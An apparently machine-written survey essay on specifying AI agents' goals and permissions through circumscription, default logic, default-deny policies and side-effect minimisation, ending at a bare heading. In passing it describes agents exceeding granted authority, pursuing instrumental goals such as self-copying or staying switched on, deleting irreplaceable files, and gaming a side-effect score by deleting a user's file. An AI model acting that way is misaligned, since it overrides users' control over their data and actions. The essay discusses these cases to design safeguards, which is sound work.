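# Specifying AI goals and permissions by logical minimisation, and the limits for learned concepts

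## What it means for a goal or a permission to hold only where required

Circumscription is a method in formal logic for drawing conclusions from what a set of statements leaves out. John McCarthy proposed it in *Circumscription* (1980) to capture a kind of common-sense reasoning. Given statements about where a property must hold, the method adds the conjecture that it holds nowhere else. McCarthy's examples concern boats and toy blocks, but the property could also be "is a goal of this AI system" or "is an action this AI system may take". Circumscription then becomes a way to limit the system's goals or permissions to those the stated rules require.

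Suppose a user has told an assistant program with access to their files that it may delete folder d1, and has told it nothing else. Most people would conclude that the assistant may not delete another folder, d2, but this does not follow in ordinary logic. Explaining why requires four terms. A predicate is an expression, such as "the assistant may do this", that is true or false of each thing in some collection. Its extension is the set of things of which it is true. A model, in logic, is one complete way things could be that makes all the stated rules true (not a trained network). A set of rules entails a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every model of those rules.

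Suppose the disk holds only d1 and d2. The user's one rule then has two models. The extension of the permission predicate contains only the deletion of d1 in one model and both deletions in the other. The rule entails that the assistant may delete d1, because this is true in both models. It does not entail that the assistant may delete d2, or that it may not, because each claim is true in only one model. On a disk with ten folders, the rule has 512 models, ranging from one that permits only the deletion of d1 to one that permits all ten deletions.

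The gap matters more now that AI systems act on their users' behalf. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that the harm an AI agent does lies in the relation between the authority its action exercises and the authority the user granted, and that this relation is absent from the text the system processes. According to the same paper, frontier systems exceed their granted authority even in ordinary use. The written specification in *SIGMA* (2026) tries to close the gap with a plain-English instruction not to extrapolate permissions from one task or domain to another. Circumscription is one way to express such an instruction in logic.

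Goals need the same treatment. A goal predicate is true of the outcomes the system is meant to bring about, while a permission predicate is true of the actions it may take. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems for AI agents, makes a similar distinction and notes that permissions must sometimes work against the user's aims. If a user asks for more disk space, deleting d2 would serve that goal, but the user has not allowed the assistant to delete it.

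### Conclusions that a new fact can withdraw

Adding the sentence "the assistant may delete nothing else" fixes this only while the user's permissions stay the same. If the user later allows the assistant to delete d2 as well, the new permission contradicts the added sentence, which somebody then has to find and rewrite.

Ordinary logic offers no way around this because it is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. McCarthy explains why in terms of both proofs and models. A proof from a set of sentences uses only those sentences and what follows from them, so it remains a proof when the set grows. Every model of the larger set is also a model of the smaller one, so anything true in all models of the smaller set is true in all models of the larger set. If the permission for d1 alone entailed that d2 is off limits, it would still entail that after the user had allowed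 d2.

The conclusion about d2 should hold today but not tomorrow. Reasoning that works this way is called nonmonotonic, and people do it constantly. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), someone sees wet streets and infers that it has rained. They drop the inference when they remember that the city cleans the streets that day and notice that the rooftops are dry, even though the streets are still wet.

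### The qualification problem

McCarthy came to this kind of reasoning through planning. In 1960 he had proposed a program that would store what it knew mainly as sentences of logic and choose actions by deducing what it should do. Such a program needs rules about when actions succeed. For example, a rowboat will get someone across a river if the oars and rowlocks are present, are unbroken and fit each other. The qualification problem is that however many conditions a rule lists, someone can think of another.

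McCarthy's longer illustration is an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat them. McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to a man who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor excludes. When McCarthy excludes bridges, the man proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. When McCarthy tells him the official solution, he objects that the boat may leak or that a sea monster may swallow it.

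Adding exclusions one at a time will never satisfy him. The alternative is to assume that nothing of the relevant kinds exists beyond what the puzzle and common knowledge require, which rules out the bridge and the helicopter. It also seems to rule out the oars, since the puzzle does not mention them. McCarthy avoids this by phrasing the common knowledge as a rule that a boat can carry people across a river unless something prevents it. The reasoner then assumes there are no obstacles to the crossing beyond those required, and a lack of oars would be an obstacle. This means treating "something that prevents the use of the boat" as a kind of object in the language, which he expected some philosophers to resist.

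Suppose a program is planning to move one block onto another. It has a rule that the move succeeds unless something prevents it, and a list of obstacles: one of the two objects is not a block, something is already on top of one of them, or the block to be moved is too heavy. Circumscribing "prevents" gives the conjecture that there are no other kinds of obstacle, so if none of these holds, the program concludes that the move will work. McCarthy acknowledged that this conclusion is only as reliable as the program's search for relevant facts.

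That is why he distinguished puzzles from life. In a puzzle, the convention that nothing unmentioned exists is a rule of inference, but someone at a real river would treat the same conclusion as a hypothesis. Permissions are more like the puzzle. Whether the assistant may delete d2 depends on what the user has granted, so the people involved can agree that silence means no, as in the default-deny rule in computer security. By contrast, whether d1 contains the only copy of a tax return is a fact about the disk, and the assistant can only guess at it if nobody has mentioned it. Assuming few permissions also makes a system less ready to act, whereas assuming few obstacles makes it readier.

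McCarthy argued against using probabilities to treat the bridge as merely unlikely. He said that nobody can assign a probability to the cannibals' whole situation, let alone to a bridge given that situation, and that people settle on the normal reading before they think of bridges at all. The second point is a claim about psychology, and he offered no experiment to support it. For permissions, there is a simpler reason not to rely on probabilities, which is that this user has not allowed the assistant to delete d2, even if nine in ten users would.

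### Minimal models

McCarthy's simplest formal example starts with the facts that A, B and C are blocks. In ordinary logic, these facts leave open whether there are other blocks. Circumscribing "is a block" adds the conclusion that A, B and C are the only ones. If we then add the fact that D is a block, that conclusion no longer follows, even though we have retracted none of the original facts. Circumscribing again gives A, B, C and D as the only blocks.

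The idea behind this is the minimal model. A model is minimal if no other model differs from it only in having one or more blocks removed. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model. For the ten-folder disk, only one of the 512 models is minimal, and in it the assistant may delete d1 and no other folder. If the user later allows d2, the only minimal model is the one in which the assistant may delete just d1 and d2.

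There can be more than one minimal model. From "A is a block or B is a block", McCarthy derives that either A is the only block or B is. Similarly, an assistant might have a record that the user approved deleting folder d1 or folder d2, without specifying which. In one minimal model, only deleting d1 is permitted, and in the other, only deleting d2 is. Since neither deletion is permitted in both, an assistant that acts only on conclusions true in every minimal model will delete nothing, which is sensible. But it will also conclude that the user did not approve both deletions, even though the record leaves that possibility open.

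### Closed worlds and default rules

Database researchers had a similar convention, which Raymond Reiter named the closed-world assumption in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977). Under this convention, a basic fact that does not follow from the database is treated as false. For example, someone who finds no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse on Air Canada flight 103 concludes that the flight does not go there. The convention saves a lot of writing. Even in a small table of four teachers and three students, four entries record who teaches whom, and it would take eight more to record who does not. But Reiter was explicit that the convention presumes complete knowledge of the domain. If the database has gaps, facts that are merely unknown are treated as false.

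The closed-world assumption also fails when a database contains only "A or B". The database proves neither A nor B, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts "A or B". Reiter proved that this cannot happen in Horn databases, whose statements each contain at most one positive claim. Circumscription avoids the contradiction because it keeps to models that satisfy the facts. It is also more selective, since it makes the extensions of only chosen predicates as small as possible, whereas the closed-world assumption does this for all predicates (Brachman and Levesque 2005, lecture slides).

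Default logic instead uses individual rules, called defaults. Each default has a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion. If the prerequisite is known and there is no evidence against the justification, a reasoner may draw the conclusion. For example, a reasoner that knows Tweety is a bird, and has no evidence that Tweety cannot fly, concludes that Tweety flies. *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter, 1979) describes such conclusions as beliefs that later observations may modify or overturn.

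Circumscription can yield general conclusions that a default applied case by case cannot. Suppose a program assumes by default that one block is not on another unless the facts explicitly place it there. McCarthy observed that the program may be able to conclude of each individual block that it is not on block A, but cannot conclude that there are no blocks on A. Similarly, a default against deletion would let the assistant rule out deleting d2, d3 and d4 one by one. Circumscription yields "no deletion except that of d1", which also covers folders that nobody has named.

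McCarthy was comparing his own method, circumscription, with its rivals, but he also described a case that suits it badly. If a train may be on the tracks, it is unsafe to cross them. The reasoner should conclude that crossing is unsafe because a train may be there, without concluding that one is. Circumscription does not deal with possibility directly, and McCarthy conceded that its treatment of this case might not be completely satisfactory.

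### Concepts without a written definition

All of these methods start from predicates that somebody has written down. Engineers train a neural network, however, by adjusting its numerical weights until its outputs fit a body of examples. They do not have to define any categories, and the finished weights do not come with a list of definitions. The trained system still sorts cases, for example by treating some files as temporary or some messages as private. A learned concept is a category that a system applies because of its training, without a written definition.

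Some researchers name the categories in advance by building neuro-symbolic systems, which join a neural network to a layer of logical reasoning. The designers choose the symbols, and the network learns when each one applies. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) describes these concepts as "neural predicates", with truth values anywhere from 0 to 1. "This file is temporary" might come out at 0.7, so the predicate has an extension only once somebody picks a cut-off. The predicates' meanings are also uncertain. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) draws on earlier findings that training such a system on final answers, in a way that respects correct prior knowledge, does not guarantee that its predicates mean what the designers intended. Networks can predict accurately with predicates that mix up unrelated concepts.

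Folder d1 does not raise this difficulty, because the file system determines which folder it is. The difficulty arises if the instruction is instead "you may delete temporary files". Minimisation still keeps the permission as small as the rules allow, but the rules now cover whatever the network classifies as temporary. McCarthy considered programs that reach their conclusions without manipulating sentences, and thought it often useful to analyse them as if they believed certain sentences. That may help an observer describe a trained system, but the observer then chooses the sentences and the predicates in them.

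### Separate literatures

No published work appears to apply circumscription, by name, to the goals of a trained system. This is inferred only from not having found any, so such a paper may exist.

The most closely related work uses default logic, in a version by the philosopher John Horty that ranks some defaults above others. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) applies it to artificial moral agents. A default is triggered when its premise holds, and is defeated if a higher-ranked triggered default supports the opposite conclusion. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) applies the same logic to AI alignment. In one of its cases, a language model in a therapy setting has one default to protect privacy-sensitive data and another to follow the patient's explicit wishes. Horty's logic determines which default prevails when they conflict, but it does not by itself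 make the extension of a predicate as small as possible. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests how language models handle default inferences, so it concerns their reasoning rather than their goals.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that philosophy, AI and legal computing already have formal systems for argument, preference and duty, but that these still need to be joined to probability theory, decision theory and machine learning. Anyone who wants to specify an AI system's goals or permissions by minimisation therefore has to assemble the method from several fields. Minimal models come from nonmonotonic logic, rules about what an agent may or must do come from deontic logic, and ways of enforcing those rules come from computer security. The evidence about trained systems comes from research on concept learning and alignment, mostly from experiments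 designed to answer other questions. Logicians proved their theorems for predicates whose meanings were already settled.

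## Writing the rules for goals, permissions and side effects

Anyone writing such a specification has to decide whether to minimise the set of outcomes the system aims at, the set of actions it may take, or the amount it changes in the world along the way. These decisions are separate because a system with a single harmless goal can still reach it by unacceptable means, and an action the user has allowed can still have effects nobody wanted.

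### Goals and the means to them

This example has five possible outcomes, g0 to g4, and two rules: g0 is a goal, and whatever is needed for a goal is also a goal. Here g1 is needed for g0, g2 is needed for g1, and g3 and g4 are unrelated to the others. For the file assistant, g0 might be 50 gigabytes of free disk space, g1 the removal of folder d2, and g2 administrator rights, which the assistant needs to remove d2. Outcome g3 might be an empty browser history, and g4 a second copy of the assistant running on another machine.

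In every model of these rules, g0 is a goal, which makes g1 a goal, which in turn makes g2 a goal. Each of g3 and g4 may or may not be a goal, so there are four models. In the only minimal model, the goals are just g0, g1 and g2.

McCarthy's formula for circumscription gives the same result. Let A(P) be the rules about a predicate P. Circumscribing P adds the following claim for every predicate Φ that one might put in P's place:

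[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))

In words, if Φ also obeys the rules, and everything that is Φ is P, then everything that is P is Φ. Here P means "is a goal". Let Φ be true of exactly g0, g1 and g2. Φ obeys both rules, and everything that is Φ is a goal because the rules force those three outcomes to be goals. Every goal is therefore Φ, so g0, g1 and g2 are the only goals.

McCarthy gave an example with the same structure. If block x is on block y, then x is above y, and if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z. Circumscribing "above" means that x is above y only if a chain of blocks, each on the next, connects x to y. In the same way, an outcome is a goal only if a chain of "needed for" links connects it to g0. Outcomes therefore cannot be goals just because they are needed for each other. If g3 and g4 were needed only for each other, a model with both as goals would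 satisfy the rules, but minimisation would remove both goals because no chain connects them to g0.

So the assistant does not get the goal of copying itself merely because nobody ruled it out. But g1 and g2 remain, and the user may care more about keeping d2 than about free space. g1 and g2 are instrumental goals, meaning outcomes worth pursuing only because something else requires them. AI safety researchers worry particularly about instrumental goals such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off. Minimisation does not remove such goals when they are necessary. If g0 requires the assistant to stay switched on, then staying on is a goal in every model, including the smallest.

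The specifier could drop the second rule, which would shrink the extension to g0 alone. This would change little in practice, because a planner that pursues g0 still has to bring about g1 and g2. But if the user withdraws g0 while the rule is in place, circumscribing again removes all three goals, whereas if g1 and g2 had been listed by hand, they would remain until somebody deleted them.

"Needed" is also narrower than "used". If the assistant could free the space by compressing videos instead, removing d2 would not be necessary. The rule would then make neither method a goal, and the assistant would choose between them on some other basis, which could go wrong. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) describe a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90%. Its goal is already as small as it could be, but the agent achieves it by deleting irreplaceable files without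 backing them up.

### What silence means for permissions

Suppose the user has said that the assistant may delete d1 and must not delete d3, and has not mentioned the other eight folders on the disk. Under a closed policy, an action is forbidden unless somebody has permitted it, so the specifier minimises "permitted" and the assistant may delete only d1. Under an open policy, an action is permitted unless somebody has forbidden it, so the specifier minimises "forbidden" and the assistant may delete all nine folders other than d3.

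*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) traces deontic logic to the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. In *Norm and Action* (1963), von Wright drew a related distinction between two kinds of permission. An act is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted if the authority has also considered it and decided to allow it. Deleting d1 is strongly permitted, but deleting d2 is only weakly permitted. A closed policy lets the system act only on strong permissions, while an open policy also accepts weak ones.

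Under an open policy, actions are permitted unless a rule prohibits them, so express permission matters when it makes an exception to a general prohibition. *Authorization and Obligation Policies in Dynamic Systems* (Gelfond and Lobo, 2008) gives an example in which one rule prohibits military officers from commanding a mission they authorised, and another permits colonels to do so. Without the second rule, the prohibition would apply to colonels too.

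The standard argument for closed policies in computer security comes from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless it has been explicitly permitted. One reason is that the designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some of the objects in it, and it is safer if nobody can reach those. Another is that someone who is wrongly refused access will usually complain, while access that is wrongly allowed may go unnoticed in normal use. This argument rests on design experience rather than measurement, but it applies well to the file assistant. A user will soon find out if the assistant could not delete something, but may take months to notice that it wrongly deleted a folder.

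Under Saltzer and Schroeder's separate principle of least privilege, each program should hold only the permissions its job requires. Minimisation provides fail-safe defaults but not least privilege. If the user carelessly gives the assistant permission to delete every folder, the smallest extension of "permitted" still includes deleting each of them.

### A language for permissions and obligations

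Gelfond and Lobo's language, AOPL (Authorization and Obligation Policy Language), lets a specifier write such rules for an agent in a changing environment. Each statement makes an action permitted, not permitted, obligatory or not obligatory under given conditions. A statement can be strict, or begin with "normally" and allow exceptions. The language's meaning is defined by translation into answer set programming, in which a solver computes the sets of conclusions, called answer sets, that the rules support.

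Inclezan (2023), in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies*, restates Gelfond and Lobo's definitions. For a single action, they amount to this:

- The action is strongly compliant if the policy entails that it is permitted.
- It is weakly compliant if the policy does not entail that it is not permitted.
- It is non-compliant if the policy entails that it is not permitted.

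Inclezan proved that every strongly compliant action is also weakly compliant, much as von Wright's strong permissions are also weak permissions. She calls an action underspecified if the policy neither permits nor forbids it, as with deleting d2.

AOPL therefore has neither default built in. A specifier who wants a closed policy can add a blanket rule that normally no action is permitted. Strict permissions override this rule automatically, but a permission that begins with "normally" does not. Unless the specifier ranks that permission above the blanket rule, the solver returns one answer set in which the action is permitted and another in which it is not.

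The blanket rule can also make obligations clash with prohibitions. In standard deontic logic, whatever is obligatory is permitted, but AOPL does not assume this, so a policy can both require and prohibit an action. Inclezan's framework reports clashes involving obligations to the policy's author and grades them by urgency. The highest grade is for an action that is both required and prohibited, and the lowest is for one that is required but underspecified. Adding the blanket rule moves every clash of the lowest grade to the highest. For example, an assistant that must clear temporary files every night, but has no express permission to delete anything, will break a rule whether or not it deletes the files.

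### When default denial blocks a necessary action

Default denial blocks necessary actions whenever the list of permissions is incomplete, and nobody can list in advance every action a general-purpose assistant will need. Suppose the user lets the assistant delete d1, but a backup program has locked the folder. The assistant has no permission to stop that program, so it cannot delete d1.

Fixing this by also permitting whatever is needed for a permitted action would make permissions spread in the same way as goals, because the new rule has the same form as the rule about goals. The assistant would be allowed to stop the backup program, and also to acquire administrator rights if stopping the program required them. People often give employees this kind of implied authority, but they rely on the employee's sense of what the employer would accept, which the rule doesn't include.

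Looking for the gaps before the system runs is safer. Inclezan warned that an agent looking for the most compliant plan may never choose an action that the policy's author left out by mistake. Her framework detects underspecified actions and shows whether the policy has no rule about the action or has one whose conditions do not hold. In the second case, it also reports which facts are missing. The policy's author still has to decide whether each gap was deliberate. The framework cannot find gaps for actions missing from the domain description.

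Another reply is to let the agent use unlisted actions, but only as a second choice. Meyer and Inclezan (2021), in *APIA*, objected to agents that blindly obey prohibitions even when doing so is harmful. In their architecture, the agent's controller can tell it to prefer plans that certainly comply with the policy and, if there are none, to accept plans that only possibly comply.

Harders and Inclezan (2023) later defined three modes of behaviour, including Safe and Normal. In Safe mode, the agent first maximises the percentage of its actions that are expressly permitted and then considers the plan's length. Normal mode reverses these priorities. Both modes exclude prohibited actions but allow underspecified ones, so even Safe mode is an open policy with a preference for expressly permitted actions. In principle, an agent could raise the percentage by padding its plan with harmless permitted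 actions while still taking the one underspecified action that matters.

In the third mode, Risky, the agent looks for the shortest plan and ignores the policy. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) replaces this mode with a version of AOPL in which breaking a rule carries a numerical penalty. In its traffic example, a self-driving car has to cross a small town. In an emergency, the car puts time first and chooses a route that takes 30 time units and incurs 15 penalty points for speeding and ignoring a "Do not enter" sign. Otherwise it puts avoiding penalties first and takes 67 units with no violations. In both cases the car must stop for pedestrians and near stopped school buses, because the designers added a constraint that excludes any plan in which it doesn't.

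They compared this system with Harders and Inclezan's on two sets of problems. On problems that involved moving through a building with locked doors and fires, the new system finished in under half a second, while the older one took two to four seconds. The new system was slower on the traffic problems, taking about 4 to 19 seconds compared with less than 2, partly because it also had to choose good driving speeds. In one scenario, the older system produced a shorter plan that didn't include stopping for pedestrians.

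Penalties make sense when the rules describe things that are bad to varying degrees. Merhout and Inclezan use them to schedule hospital nurses. Understaffing a shift adds a penalty of 5 plus the number of missing nurses, and failing to give a nurse consecutive days off adds 3. A schedule may be unable to satisfy every rule, so the program needs a way to choose between violations. Penalties don't suit the user's control over d2, because they would turn "you may not delete this" into "you may delete this if the benefit is large enough", which the user never agreed to. An absolute constraint would preserve the prohibition but bring back the original drawback.

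Older work on access control offers ways to relax default denial without assigning a penalty for doing so. Bettini, Jajodia and colleagues, in *Provisions and Obligations in Policy Management and Security Applications*, argued that many systems need more than a yes-or-no answer, and proposed attaching conditions that someone must meet before or after the decision. The assistant might be allowed to stop the backup program if it first asks the user and later restarts the program. Breaux, Antón and colleagues (2005), in *Enforceability vs. Accountability in Electronic Policies*, separated policies that software can enforce from those for which people are held accountable. Accountability lets necessary work go ahead, but it is better suited to actions that someone can later undo than to deleting the only copy of a folder.

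Some proposals for AI safety start from prohibitions instead. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose that AI systems should avoid violating negative human rights, which protect people from harmful interference. They separate these constraints from the system's positive goals, and would have adjudicators, organised like courts, decide what counts as a violation. Before acting, an AI system would usually predict their decision and discard any plan it expected them to rule a violation. This is an open policy with very general prohibitions, so it covers situations that nobody listed, but only as well as the system can predict the adjudicators' decisions. Open and closed policies can also be combined. For example, a user can give an assistant a closed list of folders it may delete while a regulator sets prohibitions that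 apply to every system.

### Protecting parts of the world from change

A permitted action taken for a permitted goal can still have side effects. If another program keeps its settings in the folder d1, deleting d1 breaks that program, even though the user wanted the space and allowed the deletion.

Weld and Etzioni addressed this problem with two kinds of constraint, which they called dont-disturb and restore. A dont-disturb constraint contains a condition C, such as "this file exists or there is a copy of it on tape", which applies to every file. Let W₀ describe the world before the agent acts and Wⱼ the world after its j-th action. A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every j and every particular case Cθ of the condition (here, every particular file):

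if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so the constraint requires that whatever met the condition at the start still meets it after each action. If somebody lost a file last week, the agent does not have to recover it, but it must not lose another. Two requirements to make something true can contradict each other, but dont-disturb constraints cannot, because an agent can satisfy any number of them by doing nothing.

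A restore constraint applies only at the end of the plan, so an agent may decompress a file to search it as long as it compresses the file again afterwards. Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb constraints above the user's orders, and the user's orders above restore constraints. The agent should therefore refuse an order to free disk space if the only way is to destroy valuable files, but it should leave a file uncompressed if that is the only way to carry out an order.

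To apply dont-disturb constraints, the planner checks the effects of each action before adding it to a plan. Suppose it is considering deleting a file called paper.tex, which is not on tape. It has four possible responses:

- It can disavow the effect, if the effect was already true at the start. This fails because the file exists.
- It can confront the effect, if the effect occurs only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false. This fails because deletion always removes the file.
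- It can evade the violation by adding a step that makes the deletion harmless, such as copying the file to tape.
- It can refuse the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

The check is quick. Its running time grows with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the size of the constraint. But Weld and Etzioni reported no experiments, and assumed that the agent knows everything relevant about the initial situation, that actions have predictable results, and that nobody else changes anything. They presented the paper as a call to arms and asked how to relax those assumptions.

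The later paper *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studied a stricter kind of constraint, in which a condition must stay false throughout a plan, whereas a dont-disturb constraint allows violations that were there at the start. The planner learns during its search which situations lead inevitably to the forbidden condition. In a large experiment, the paper's methods often did better than only discarding situations in which the condition was already true.

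Both approaches protect only what somebody has listed, so they allow changes to anything else, just as an open policy allows any action it doesn't forbid. The closed alternative treats every change as unwanted unless the goal requires it.

### Minimising side effects

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*. They define a side effect as any change a plan causes that was not explicitly part of the goal. They represent a situation as a list of true facts, under the closed-world assumption, and an action as the facts it adds and removes. Their simplest method looks for a plan that reaches the goal with as few side effects as possible.

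This is close to circumscribing a predicate "changed", but circumscription prefers one set of changes to another only if the first is a proper subset of the second. If one plan changes fact a and another changes facts b and c, neither set contains the other, so both plans can be minimal. Klassen and colleagues count the changes and choose the first plan. Counting lets the planner choose between plans more often, but it treats every change as equally bad unless the specifier assigns weights.

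A count also does not reflect who is affected. Klassen and colleagues proposed two other measures, based on what other agents can do after the plan ends. One counts the goals that another agent could reach before the plan but cannot reach after it. The other counts the goals that another agent can no longer reach by its existing method, even if a different method would work. Preserving the robot's own abilities is not enough, because a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf can still reach it when shorter agents cannot.

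In the main example, a robot truck drives across a grid to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain, but neither can cross oil. If the truck takes the direct route, it blocks all three goals. The truck can also clean up to three squares. A plan that cleans the right ones blocks only one goal, although the raccoon has to take a different path to the fountain.

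The researchers rewrote each problem so that an existing kind of planner could minimise side effects. After reaching the goal, the planner must go through the facts and mark each as changed or unchanged. Each changed fact adds a one-point penalty, so the complete plan with the lowest penalty has the fewest side effects. To preserve other agents' goals, the rewritten problem also makes the planner check whether each of the other agents could still succeed after the planner's own plan, and adds a penalty for each goal left out of reach.

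They tested the methods on the wildlife example and on problems adapted from three standard planning domains (zenotravel, floortile and storage). The table gives five of the twelve problems.

| Problem | Ordinary plan: facts changed | Ordinary plan: goals blocked | Plan with fewest changes: facts changed | Plan with fewest changes: goals blocked | Plan preserving others' goals: goals blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
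| Wildlife | 17 | 3 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Zenotravel A | 7 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Floortile A | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Floortile C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Storage C | 14 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A plan that changes less can still do as much harm, or more. In the wildlife problem, the plan with the fewest changes avoided four side effects but blocked as many goals as the ordinary plan. In the first floortile problem, such a plan made two changes instead of six but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Plans made to preserve other agents' goals did better, but someone had to supply the list of goals. Ordinary planning blocked no goals in seven of the twelve problems, so there was often nothing to improve. The researchers found it difficult to draw general conclusions from so few domains.

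All of the methods took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning, which needed about half a second. Irrelevant objects made them much slower. For one storage problem, preparing and finding the plan with the fewest changes took about 8 seconds. Tripling the number of objects without changing the task increased the time to more than 200 seconds.

The tests also did not address an objection that Dario Amodei and colleagues raised in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). A system that tries to keep the world as it was may resist changes made by other people or by nature. Klassen and colleagues avoided this by assuming that nobody else acts until the plan is finished. On a real disk, the user may save a file while the assistant is working, and an assistant that counted this as a side effect could improve its score by deleting the file. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and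 colleagues, 2022) addressed side effects in reinforcement learning, where a system learns its behaviour from rewards rather than searching for a plan.

A planner can also count only changes that its vocabulary can express. If the vocabulary does not distinguish broken vases from whole ones, breaking a vase counts as no change. Klassen and colleagues noted that people usually design planning domains by hand for particular tasks, and often leave out the symbols needed to describe side effects. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, regard some incompleteness as inevitable for systems in the open world.

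Learning a domain's description from data might provide a larger vocabulary. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, argued that this could help planners recognise side effects that their users had not considered. They also warned that people might then more often write incomplete goals that do not account for all the ways a plan could change the environment.

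## Choosing which predicates to minimise, hold fixed or let vary

McCarthy's 1980 formula lets one predicate change and holds all others fixed, but most rules about permissions involve several predicates. Whether the file assistant may delete a folder could depend on what the user requested, whether the folder holds personal data and whether the request is an exception to the usual rule. When minimising permissions, the specifier has to decide whether to minimise each of these predicates too, hold it fixed or let it vary. Lifschitz, in *Circumscriptive Theories*, calls these decisions a circumscription policy and notes that each application needs its own. With the same rules, one policy can permit a deletion, another can rule it out, and a third can leave it undecided.

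### The general formula

Each predicate is minimised, varied or fixed. The specifier wants a minimised predicate's extension to be as small as possible. A varied predicate's extension may change in any way that helps shrink the extensions of minimised predicates. A fixed predicate's extension stays the same throughout the comparison.

Let A be the rules, P the minimised predicates and Z the varied ones. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, give this definition:

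CIRC[A; P; Z] = A(P, Z) ∧ ¬∃p ∃z [A(p, z) ∧ p < P]

The first part, A(P, Z), means that P and Z satisfy the rules. The symbols ¬∃p ∃z mean "there are no p and z such that", where p and z are alternative extensions for P and Z. A(p, z) means that these alternatives also satisfy the rules. For a single predicate, p < P means that everything in p is also in P, but something in P is not in p. The whole formula means that P and Z satisfy the rules, and no other choice of extensions for them satisfies the rules and makes P smaller.

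The formula never compares z with Z, so a varied predicate can gain members as well as lose them. Fixed predicates appear only inside A, and the formula considers no alternatives to them. If nothing varies, the formula differs from McCarthy's 1980 version only in that the older version compares P just with alternatives that a formula of the language can describe. Perlis and Minker, in *Completeness Results for Circumscription*, proved that when the rules have only finite models, even the older version yields exactly the conclusions that are true in every minimal model. A disk with a fixed list of folders meets that condition.

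The same definition can be put in terms of models. Model M₁ is at least as good as model M₂ when:

- both contain the same things;
- both give every fixed predicate the same extension;
- the extension of each minimised predicate in M₁ is contained in its extension in M₂.

M₁ is strictly better if this holds and the reverse does not. A model of the rules is minimal if no other model of the rules is strictly better. Brewka and colleagues state the theorem that a model satisfies CIRC[A; P; Z] exactly when it is minimal in this sense.

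Some rules have models but no minimal ones. Suppose a user tells the assistant that some number of backup copies is acceptable, and that if n copies are acceptable then so are n + 1. Minimising "acceptable" over the whole numbers never ends, because "4 or more" is a smaller set than "3 or more", and "5 or more" is smaller still. Every model has a smaller one, so the circumscribed rules are inconsistent. Brewka and colleagues report that this cannot happen if the rules make only claims about all things, with none of the form "there is some", and no functions vary. It also cannot happen if the domain is finite, as it is when the copies must fit on a disk.

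### Three folders and nine models

Suppose the disk holds only d1, d2 and d3, and the specifier writes two rules:

Requested(d1)

∀x(Requested(x) → Permitted(x))

The user has requested the deletion of folder d1, and the assistant may delete any folder whose deletion the user has requested. Deleting d1 is therefore both requested and permitted in every model. Deleting d2 may be neither, both, or permitted without being requested, but it cannot be requested without being permitted, because that would break the second rule. The same three possibilities exist for d3, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 models.

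| Model | Requested | Permitted | Minimal if Requested is fixed | Minimal if Requested varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d1 | d1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | d1 | d1, d2 | no | no |
| 3 | d1 | d1, d3 | no | no |
| 4 | d1 | d1, d2, d3 | no | no |
| 5 | d1, d2 | d1, d2 | yes | no |
| 6 | d1, d2 | d1, d2, d3 | no | no |
| 7 | d1, d3 | d1, d3 | yes | no |
| 8 | d1, d3 | d1, d2, d3 | no | no |
| 9 | d1, d2, d3 | d1, d2, d3 | yes | no |

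Minimising Permitted with Requested fixed compares only models that have the same requests. Model 1 is preferred to models 2, 3 and 4, model 5 to model 6, and model 7 to model 8. No other model has the same requests as model 9, so it remains too. In models 1, 5, 7 and 9, the permitted deletions are exactly the requested ones. The rules still do not settle whether the assistant may delete d2, because the user has requested its deletion in models 5 and 9 but not in models 1 and 7.

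If Requested varies, every model can be compared with every other. In model 1 the assistant may delete only d1, and in all the others it may delete d1 and something else, so only model 1 is minimal. It follows that the assistant may not delete d2, and also that the user never requested the deletion of d2. The second conclusion is about the user's behaviour, and it follows only because fewer requests mean fewer permissions.

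Minimising Requested and letting Permitted vary would instead keep models 1 to 4, which determine what the user requested but leave d2 undetermined again.

### Variables and parameters

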